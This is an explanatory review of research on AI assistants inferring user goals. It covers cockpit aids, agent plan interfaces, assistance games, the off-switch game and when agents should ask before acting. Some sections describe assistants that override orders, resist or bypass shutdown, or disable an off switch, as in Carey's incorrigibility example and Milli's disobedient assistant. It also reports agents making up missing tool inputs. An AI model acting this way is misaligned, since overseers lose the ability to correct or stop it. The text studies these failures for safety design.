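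Military pilots reviewed 45 of the associate's interventions and found 87% useful, but they clearly understood the type of intervention in only 78%. So pilots found at least 9% useful without clearly understanding what type of help they were getting. This is some evidence against the idea that pilots must understand an aid's behaviour before they value it. However, the associate did announce each takeover in a synthetic voice and keep a list of the tasks it had adopted. The study also had no comparison condition, and Brand and Schulte concluded that the system needed to be more transparent, perhaps by announcing changes in the division of work beforehand.

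The other study tested separately the effects of seeing what the automation is doing and deciding whether it makes a change, which the helicopter's buttons had combined. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators do four cockpit-like tasks at once on a simple simulator. When a model of their workload predicted that they had too much or too little to do, the software either offered to change which tasks it was handling or changed them without asking. In half the sessions, a panel explained the automation's state and its reasons. Each aviator flew with both kinds of change, with and without the panel.

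The panel increased pilots' workload, reduced their understanding of the situation, and did not significantly increase their trust. Being able to accept or decline a handover improved both their trust and their understanding. The best combination overall was having that choice without the panel, and the worst was having the panel with forced handovers.

This supports the part of Funk and Miller's fourth step about giving the user a say. It gives less support to the part about visibility, but doesn't refute it. The automation responded to estimated workload, so it had no inferred goal that an aviator could recognise as wrong. A panel of reasons also takes longer to read than a button labelled "Attack". Vogl and colleagues recommend showing explanations on demand or only in certain phases, and four short labels are arguably closer to that recommendation than to the panel they tested.

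### Visible plans in AI agents

Some AI agents now show users something like the helicopter's buttons, although they usually show a plan rather than a goal. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. If a user's request is unclear, the software asks a question. It then writes a plan as a short list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and nothing starts until the user accepts the plan.

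While the agent works, the user can watch its browser, read a description of each action, pause the agent, or take over the mouse. The agent asks for approval before certain actions, such as those it can't reverse. When it finishes, it gives an answer, and the user can review the steps and screenshots.

A plan can reveal a mistake that a goal label would not. In one of Mozannar and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a charger for a Surface laptop and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The goal is right, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger can change the step. A plan can also hide a mistake about the goal. If the inbox agent proposed to "find newsletters, archive them, and label messages from clients", the user would have to work out the goal from the steps, which would look equally sensible whether the agent was trying to save storage or make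 client mail stand out. Pilots did not have to work out the goal, because they could read the name of a task they had learned in training.

The timing also differs, because the buttons changed as the mission changed, while a user accepts most of an agent's plan before seeing what it will find. In sessions with twelve employees of a large technology company, seven edited the plan in advance, mostly to add preferences. But several changed their minds after seeing a menu or a partial result, and three were disappointed that the agent did not adopt their changes to the plan. One complained that it seemed to have a set idea of what it wanted to do. Funk and Miller's fourth step predicts this reaction, since they thought people needed to make corrections and see them accepted.

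Mozannar and colleagues also measured how much a well-informed reader of the plan could help. They replaced the user with a language model that had a human-written solution plan for each of 162 research questions. The agent completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with this simulated user, although it asked for help in only 10% of them. Part of the gain came from tasks where the agent had no answer and the simulated user supplied one. The result shows that someone who knows the task and reads every plan carefully can provide useful information, but it is weak evidence about real people, who may not know the task or read the plans carefully.

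### Whether users catch the errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for those sessions with the twelve employees, in which each participant ran three tasks at once with every feature of the interface available. Ordering a pizza went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site in five of ten, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium in ten of twelve.

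In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants found out, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

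Most of these people could see the plan, and it was reasonable. The problems came from small assumptions the agent made while carrying it out. The residence assumption is the closest to misread intent, because it concerned a fact about the user that the user had not stated.

In the next study, twelve participants, eight of them from the first group, judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited text linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. When the answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between summaries, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

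Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical. They took a sensible list of steps as a reason to trust the result, although the list contained no evidence that the agent had carried out each step correctly. Participants also liked the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with twelve people. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, by about 0.65 of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed (a difference of 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85. These are imprecise estimates from a small group, and at least the second study used answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the agent's error rate is out of date. A more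 capable agent would make fewer mistakes, but these results give no reason to think its users would be better at spotting those that remained.

When the helicopter's aid misread a crew, the screens changed in front of people who knew what they were trying to do, which made the error easier to notice than an estimated ticket price that looks just like a real one. The 1998 questionnaire, however, measured how pilots felt about the aid and how often they noticed it going wrong. It did not test whether they noticed every error, and a wrong task that stayed on a button unnoticed would not have lowered the ratings.

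## Assistance games as a theory of helping under uncertainty about goals

Most of the cockpit aids inferred a single intent for the pilot before choosing a response, so their designers never had to specify how uncertain an aid must be before it should hold back. Assistance games give a way to calculate this. An assistance game is a formal model in which a person and a machine share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore does best by learning what the person wants and, under some conditions, by letting the person stop it.

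### The definition

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the model under the name in their title, and "assistance game" came later. The game has these parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world. For the inbox, a state says where every message is and what labels it has.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the machine.
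- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of possible values of a hidden parameter θ, which encodes what the person wants.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, a single number that counts for both players.
- P₀(s, θ) is the prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and each θ before anyone acts.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

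The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn at random from the prior. The person sees θ, while the machine has only the prior. On every turn, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The machine never observes the reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected discounted total reward.

In the cockpit aids, one component inferred the task and another determined what would help. In an assistance game, the reward function covers both jobs, because it assigns a value to every action under every possible goal. It has no separate term for what the person has permitted.

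### From an action to a belief

Let b(θ) be the machine's current belief that the goal is θ. After the person takes action a in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π(a | s, θ)

Here π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a person with goal θ would do a, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling, as in the example of the helicopter's hard turn. A-PiMod's researchers took such probabilities from recordings, but in an assistance game they usually come from the reward. A common assumption is that people are "noisily rational", which makes π proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is how much the action is worth under θ and β is how erratic the person is.

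Suppose the inbox agent starts with a belief of 0.7 that the user wants client messages to stand out and 0.3 that the user wants to free some storage. The user then deletes an old message with a large attachment instead of starring a client's message. Say each action is worth 2 for the goal it serves and 0 for the other. With β = 1, the probability of deleting is 0.88 for a user who wants storage and 0.12 for one who wants client messages to stand out. Multiplying by the prior and rescaling raises the belief in storage to 0.76. With β = 3, which describes a more erratic user, the two probabilities are 0.66 and 0.34, and the belief in storage reaches only 0.45. The agent's best guess after the same click therefore depends on how erratic it assumes the user is.

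People also have a reason to behave differently when an assistant is learning from them. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office supplies, and an assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. But the assistant would then make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If the person made one of each, the assistant would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person would lose 0.02 on their own items but gain 4.1 on the assistant's. The person does better by teaching the assistant in this way whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

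### The off-switch argument in numbers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine has a reason to let a person stop it. The machine makes a single decision, which is whether to act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off, and being off has a value of 0.

Suppose the inbox agent is considering the rule that moves all automated mail out of sight. It calculates that the rule is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, because the rule may also hide some clients' payment notices. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and doing nothing yields 0. If the agent defers to a user who knows whether the rule is good, the user approves it only if it is, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

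All of that gain comes from the information in the user's answer. If the user approved half of all proposals at random, deferring would yield −1, which is worse than doing nothing. In general, the advantage of deferring is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

where U is the action's value to the person, π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value, and E is the average over the machine's beliefs. The last term is the better of acting at once and doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person always chooses correctly. It is above zero whenever the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. They compare this to a standard theorem about the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it.

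Real users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. If the user approves all good actions and a share r of the bad ones, deferring yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 × r, or 6 − 8r. At r = 0.5 that is 2. At r = 0.75 deferring is no better than doing nothing, and at r = 1 it yields −2, the same as acting without asking. If the user also refuses a fifth of the good actions, deferring yields 4.8 − 8r, and its advantage over doing nothing disappears earlier, at r = 0.6. The theory doesn't determine r for actual users, so somebody has to measure it.

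The original paper assumes a person who errs mostly when little is at stake and approves a harmful action at most half the time, so its model doesn't cover a user who clicks "yes" out of habit. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this restriction. It works out the machine's best choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the choice depends on only five statistics.

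Another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, is that the machine in their game can learn about the goal only from the person's decision. If it could get the same information another way, it might do better to disable the off switch, get that information, and then decide.

### When the true goal isn't in the prior

The calculation needs a prior that includes what the person actually wants. If a goal has a prior probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the person does.

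*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which a person gives orders and an assistant decides whether to follow them. The reward is a weighted sum of an action's features, and the assistant has to infer the weights. In one small example, there are three actions, each with two features: (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Unless the weights cancel exactly, one of the two extremes scores higher than the middle action. So if the person orders the middle action, the assistant has no weights that explain the order and won't follow it.

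An inbox agent could have the same problem. Suppose it scores every plan by storage freed and clutter removed, and the user asks it to archive half of the old mail. The user asks for only half because some of those messages may still be needed, but the agent has no feature for that. It can only explain a wish to archive everything or nothing, so it will choose one of those.

In simulations with ten possible actions and usually ten features, assistants whose models lacked some of the features obeyed less often than they should have, and some did worse than an assistant that followed every order. Assistants whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct model, but still ended up with the full benefit of acting on their own judgement. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards too many features.

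A missing feature resembles a plan missing from a cockpit task model. The Pilot's Associate and CAMA treated an action they couldn't explain as a possible error. They could be wrong, but they registered the mismatch, and the pilot was still flying the aircraft. But the belief update in an assistance game rescales the probabilities of the listed goals, so an action that fits none of them still strengthens whichever goal fits it least badly, without flagging the mismatch. The assistant may then act on that goal against the person's order.

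Milli and colleagues respond by testing the model before relying on it. Their assistant always obeys the first ten orders. It also checks how often an estimate based on a single order would have led it to choose the ordered action. With a correct model this should nearly always happen, so frequent failures suggest that the model is missing a feature, and the assistant obeys from then on. In the simulations, this helped when features were missing and did not reduce performance in the long run when none were.

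In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that the check relies on other parts of the same software. If a programming error makes the assistant treat a good action and a bad one as the same action, it will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass its own test, and then carry out the bad action every time.

Carey also built a game in which the error is in the assistant's reward function. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a sign error makes the assistant calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty assistant then takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because it calculates that the action is worth at least 2. In 5% of all cases, the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, and these cases lower the average reward by 2.5. The other cases earn at most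 2 each, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help, since the faulty assistant treats the order as evidence about θ, and its formula favours carrying on for every value of θ. If the programmers instead hard-code the assistant to obey shutdown, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the assistant down if it does anything else. That yields 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the other, or 0.9 on average. This also fails if the faulty assistant can bypass the point where the switch works.

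None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, which assumes a correct belief. But people want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong, such as a bug in software that acts as if it knows what they want. Carey asks for a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove, and thinks such a system could feasibly be described within an assistance game.

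### When the model of the person is wrong

The update also depends on how people with a given goal behave. In the inbox example, changing β changed the best guess. Milli and colleagues show that an assistant can avoid this problem by ignoring its prior and picking the goal under which the person's actions were most likely. It then makes the same choices whatever β it assumes, so in the example it would pick storage both times. However, this method discards what the assistant knew beforehand, and the result holds only if people are noisily rational.

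People's preferences may be incomplete. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who can't rank two options, for instance because each is better in a way that can't be weighed against the other. If an assistant forces a choice, the person may choose one today and the other tomorrow. This looks irrational to the assistant, so the off-switch calculation gives the person's judgement less weight. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that the options are incomparable.

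### When the machine becomes confident

Even with a good model, the assistant has less reason to defer as it learns. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20 while the probability that the action is good rises.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfectly informed user | Advantage over the best alternative | Share of good actions the user can refuse before the advantage is gone |
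|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 | All of them |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |

The user may approve bad actions in the first row and refuse good ones in the other two. At 0.99, a few mistaken refusals or a small penalty for interrupting the user is enough to make the agent stop asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and give an example where it seems right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Milli and colleagues found that the assistant obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the best orders. They also proved that, with a correct model, such an assistant never does worse on average than one that always obeys.

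So not asking is harmless as long as the assistant's confidence is justified. This objection depends on the previous two, because an assistant with a missing goal or a poor model of people can also become confident, and its own probabilities won't reveal the mistake. Deliberately keeping the assistant uncertain doesn't easily solve this, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that excess uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

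The formal guarantees come with demanding conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the agent knows everything the person has observed and that the person never requests shutdown when carrying on would be better. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person is only boundedly rational, an assistant will stay under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. A system that outputs a single best guess doesn't do this.

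### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tackled a much larger one, based on the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types including air, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A correct placement or removal earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, so a block is generally worth placing only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

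Assistants trained with a standard learning method mostly placed wrong blocks early in training, and learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network takes the game as input and predicts the person's next action and the probability of each block type at each position. A search procedure then tries out sequences of moves and scores them against those predictions, so uncertainty about the house affects every choice the assistant makes.

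Training also required a simulated person, which allowed a direct test of the objection about human models. Two of the simulated builders had learned to maximise reward. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%, and the assistants trained with these two builders did worst. The best assistants were trained with simulated builders that combined planning with imitation of real players. The imitation data came from only 18 sessions with five people.

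With one of these builders, AssistanceZero cut the number of blocks the simulated person had to place or break from 245 to 179, and built 26% of the house itself. An assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues had fine-tuned to imitate a human helper cut the number only to 241. In a 16-person study, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with its help than when they built alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, then removed the rest of the extra blocks after the player broke one.

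This is good evidence that an assistant can act usefully on a belief spread over an enormous number of goals, but weaker evidence on the objections. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the study didn't test kinds of goals that the prior left out. As on the helicopter's screens, mistakes did little harm, in this case because anyone can break a misplaced block. The assistant also didn't have to propose an action and wait for approval.

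### Correcting an assistant in one round

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that ordinary inference can leave a person with no way to correct an assistant, even in a tiny game. In the game, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to two that are already stacked. The first possible shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

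Suppose the person wants the first shape, and the robot initially gives that a probability of b. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the second shape would do that half the time, so the robot's probability rises only to 2b/(1 + b), however rational it assumes people to be. If b is 0.2, the new probability is one third. The robot still favours the second shape and puts a block on top, completing the wrong shape. The person would also have ended up with the wrong shape by putting a block on top first. Whenever b is below one third, the person can do nothing to get the shape they want.

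The remedy builds on *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), in which the person chooses actions partly to teach, and the robot interprets them that way. A person who wants the second shape should start on top, because even a naive robot can then infer the goal. So if the person starts at the side, a robot that follows this reasoning infers that they want the first shape. In the limit of full rationality, its belief in the first shape goes to 1, whatever its initial value. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible result in a class of games called action-separable, in which each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it.

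The evidence for the method comes only from calculations on the block task, without human participants, and the method depends on people using the signal. If one user in five wants the first shape and users don't think about teaching, the ordinary robot completes the right shape for 80% of them. The one-round robot completes the right shape for everyone who wants the first one but the wrong shape for half of the others, so it gets only 60% right. However, any user who learns the signal can get either shape from the one-round robot, while the ordinary robot leaves a fifth of users with no way to signal the shape they want.

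### From blocks to conversations

Requests to AI agents rarely come with a well-defined set of goals. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) restates the assistance game for agents built on language models. The state includes the conversation so far, θ is a description of the user's intent in ordinary language, and the user's messages update the agent's belief about θ. Nobody can list every such intent, and solving the game exactly is infeasible.

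Their software instead has a language model propose a few possible intents and score how well each fits the conversation, then uses the scores to choose between asking and acting. It can add and drop intents during the conversation, so a goal missing at the start can still be added later if the language model proposes it. A fixed prior of zero would rule this out. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use these scores because a language model's own probabilities often shift with typos and text length. The scores are approximations, so the proofs about exact beliefs don't automatically apply to them.

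## When an assistant should ask before acting

Suppose the inbox agent infers that the user probably wants the old newsletters out of the way. It can ask a clarifying question, such as whether "tidy" means freeing storage or making client mail easier to see. It can ask the user to confirm a specific step, such as archiving 2,300 newsletters. It can archive them immediately and rely on the user to override it if that was wrong. Or it can leave them alone.

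Clarifying questions and requests for confirmation both interrupt the user, but they obtain different information. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that a clarifying question ask only for the missing detail. A request for confirmation should state exactly what the agent is about to do and what will change, which a bare "are you sure?" does not. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) answered every question from the agents with "yes". The agents then acted in 117 of 120 cases when the question was purely about permission, but in only a third of cases when it was about timing, since "yes" doesn't specify a day.

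The cockpit aids changed displays first and let pilots correct them afterward. For some more consequential steps, such as the helicopter's spot report or CAMA's route back to the planned track, the designs let the pilot confirm. None of the designs described so far had the aid ask a pilot which of two tasks was under way, which is understandable because a question takes a busy pilot's attention and a wrong display page is quick to fix.

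### What a question is worth

Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that the user wants the newsletters archived. Archiving them is worth 10 if the user wants it, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking first subtracts 2 for the interruption but reveals what the user wants. An assistant that asks will archive them only if the answer is yes, so asking yields 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 on average. Acting without asking yields an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2L, or 8 − 0.2L, where L is the loss from an unwanted action. Acting without asking is therefore better only when L is below 10.

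More generally, if p is the probability that the user wants the action and c is the cost of a question, acting beats asking when

(1 − p) × L < c

The value of success does not affect whether the agent should ask first, because the agent obtains that value whether or not it asks. So a task's importance is not in itself a reason to act without asking.

L depends on how easily the action can be reversed. If the user can restore the newsletters in a minute, L might be 3, and acting yields 7.4. If the agent would delete them permanently, L might be 100, and acting yields −12, which is worse than doing nothing. But an undo function only helps a user who notices the mistake. Suppose the loss from a wrong archive is 2 if the user notices in time and 50 if not. If the user notices nine times out of ten, the average loss is 6.8 and the agent should act. At eight times out of ten, it is 11.6 and the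 agent should ask.

Time pressure makes asking less attractive because the action may be worth less by the time the user answers. Suppose the mailbox is nearly full and will soon reject new mail, so waiting for the user to return from lunch halves the value of archiving to 5. Asking then yields 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2, and acting is better for any L below 30. The helicopter crew under fire is a more extreme case. But urgency doesn't make a permanent deletion safer. With L at 100, acting still yields −12, so an agent that can't reach the user should do nothing.

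The rule also depends heavily on whether p is accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model picks it out. The model assigned its own actions an average probability of 0.97 but was right only 53% of the time. If asking a question carries a penalty of 2, a probability of 0.97 would justify acting without asking when the loss from a wrong action is at most about 67. The true success rate would justify it only for losses up to about 4. When the model stated its beliefs about the candidate pieces separately, the stated probabilities were much closer to its actual accuracy.

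### Horvitz's two thresholds

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, applied this kind of calculation to everyday software in 1999. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* lists his twelve principles for programs that share control with their users. Among other things, designers should account for uncertainty about the user's goal, weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks of acting, and use dialogue to resolve important doubts, taking into account that it may bother the user needlessly. They should also limit the harm from poor guesses and make the service easy to start and stop.

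To choose between doing nothing, asking and acting, Horvitz assigns a value to each option for a user who has the goal and for one who doesn't. The expected value of each option is then a straight line as the probability of the goal goes from 0 to 1, and the software picks whichever line is highest. The lines cross at two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and one between asking and acting. With the numbers from the newsletter example, they fall here:

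| Loss from an unwanted action | Do nothing | Ask | Act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Below 0.2 | Never | Above 0.2 |
| 5 | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Above 0.6 |
| 10 | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
| 40 | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.95 | Above 0.95 |
| 100 | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.98 | Above 0.98 |

The thresholds depend on the user's situation. In Horvitz's examples, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, so the software should require stronger evidence before acting. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so it should act on weaker evidence.

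Horvitz built these ideas into LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on the result, it waited, asked, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment. Users could set the two thresholds. LookOut also delayed its offers to give people time to read, and it waited longer for longer messages.

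When LookOut couldn't work out a specific day, it showed the whole week. This follows another of the principles, to do less but do it correctly when the goal is uncertain. An inbox agent could similarly label the newsletters instead of moving them. The user still had to save LookOut's draft appointment, so after a wrong guess they usually only had to close a window. Horvitz describes the design and some data on timing, but no trial of whether LookOut helped people schedule meetings better.

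### How much of Lumière reached the Office Assistant

Horvitz had worked on the same problem in Lumière, a Microsoft Research project that began in 1993. In *Lumiere Project*, he traces this work partly to earlier research on inferring airline pilots' goals in order to tailor their displays. Miller and Dorneich were probably right that Microsoft's researchers had little contact with the military associate programmes, but the Office Assistant did develop partly from aviation research.

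*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early study in which experts watched people use Excel from another room and typed advice to them. The experts could identify users' goals, but they were typically unsure and sometimes wrong. Users took even bad advice seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned, which the experts mistook for a sign that they had guessed correctly. This is a problem for any assistant that acts first and waits for corrections, because a user who goes along with a wrong guess gives it no sign of the mistake.

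The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems a user might have. It calculated a probability for each problem from the user's actions and typed questions, and it separately calculated the probability that the user would welcome help at that moment. It offered help unprompted only when the second probability passed a threshold that the user could adjust with a slider. The offer appeared in a small window that closed with a brief apology if the user ignored it.

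Microsoft shipped the Office Assistant in Office 97 with a simpler version of the goal inference and without the rule for interrupting. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the product covered far more goals, up to thousands in each application, but it used only a few recent, simple actions and didn't account for the user's experience. If the user typed a question, it ignored the user's recent actions. Salon (1997) reported that Horvitz played down the Assistant's intelligence and explained that it guessed the topic from keywords.

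The product also used its inferences only when the user asked for help. The unprompted tips came from a separate, fairly simple set of rules that the Office team had added. Horvitz recalls that the researchers worried these tips would distract people. The product didn't weigh how disruptive an interruption would be, so Clippy's reputation for interrupting is weak evidence against software that does. That reputation isn't evidence for the dropped design either. Horvitz helped create that design, and his accounts include no test of it with ordinary users over time.

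### REVOIR, step by step

LookOut had to estimate the probability of a single goal. REVOIR, the software that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published in September 2026, extends the calculation to open-ended requests, using a language model's scored list of possible meanings. At each turn, the software goes through these steps:

1. The model updates that list.
2. It proposes possible actions and estimates how well each would serve each meaning. The software averages these estimates using the scores, subtracts any cost, and takes the best result as the immediate value of acting.
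3. The model proposes several questions. For each one, the software picks a meaning at random according to the scores, simulates the answer that such a user would give, updates the scores and finds the best action again. The average result, minus the cost of reading and answering the question, is the value of asking.
4. If the user can correct an action afterwards, the software simulates those corrections in the same way and adds what it would gain from them to the value of acting.
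5. It asks the best question if asking has the higher value, and otherwise acts.

A question therefore has value only if the answer could change what the agent does. Suppose the inbox agent asks whether the user prefers folders by year or by client. The answer might rule out half of the possible meanings, but the question wastes time if the agent will archive the newsletters either way. Many earlier methods would make this mistake because they pick the question that most reduces uncertainty. With GPT-5.4-mini on ambiguous factual questions, two uncertainty-based methods came close to REVOIR's correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

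The main result comes from ADAPT, a simulated kitchen where an agent prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples of some users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for those users and 56.0% for new ones. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat always asking by about six percentage points. Without the examples, it satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly the same as always asking, with one eleventh of the questions. The rule for when to ask therefore accounts for only part of the gain, because the examples contributed and tracking each preference separately also helped substantially.

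In another test, users could correct a wrong answer. With a small model, REVOIR then asked fewer questions, and its total clarifications (questions plus corrections) also fell. Every other method needed more questions and more total clarifications. REVOIR's drop in questions matches the effect of a lower L in the newsletter example.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested ordinary reasoning agents, which work through a problem in text before responding but don't calculate the value of asking a question. As GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort rose above "low", it asked for very few clarifications, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the extra reasoning goes into composing a better answer rather than considering whether to ask.

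Simulated users supplied all the answers and corrections in these experiments. For the factual questions, human annotators agreed with the simulator about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, which is reasonable but doesn't show how real people react to being questioned. The researchers chose the penalty for asking a question rather than measuring it. In the kitchen it was almost zero, 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. REVOIR also plans only one question ahead. It asked all its questions before starting to cook, but an inbox agent often learns what it needs to ask only after it has started work.

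### How often models ask

In most other recent measurements, models asked too rarely. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models office tasks with a piece of information missing, along with a tool for asking the user. Over 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through.

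For questions about the goal, that is probably too late. In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues disabled the tool and supplied the missing information at fixed points. When the goal was unclear, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.78 if the information arrived a tenth of the way through, 0.50 at three tenths and 0.39 at seven tenths, compared with 0.40 if it never arrived. Information about which data to use helped until about halfway through. Some of these figures rest on few tasks, but the pattern makes sense because more of the work depends on the goal, and a late answer means redoing it.

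Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 575 ambiguous factual questions. Most models recognised well over half of the questions as ambiguous when asked to judge them, but when asked to answer them, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time. The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because many models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often. That could matter for agents, which usually search a user's files before acting and may treat relevant results as a sign that the request was clear.

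In the puzzle experiment, Poelitz and colleagues found that models asked for clarification on 3.5% (GPT-4.1) to 16.7% (GPT-5) of instructions. The error rate rose from 0% with very detailed instructions to 77% with vague ones. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier work with similar findings. On one benchmark, ten models became less likely to ask as conversations grew longer, and on another, agents tended to make up missing inputs for their tools.

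Pochampally compared what ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, said they would do with what they did. All ten asked the user less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action in the same scenario. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a developer who tests a model only by having it judge proposed actions could badly overestimate how often it will ask when carrying out tasks. When judging, the models chose to act less often if the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model, although some of the paired scenarios also differed in other ways.

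Simply telling a model to ask more questions doesn't work well. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), a strategy that favoured clarification lengthened conversations with a simulated user from 1.9 turns to 4.2 on one set of ambiguous questions, while accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. Many of the clarifying questions were repetitive or irrelevant.

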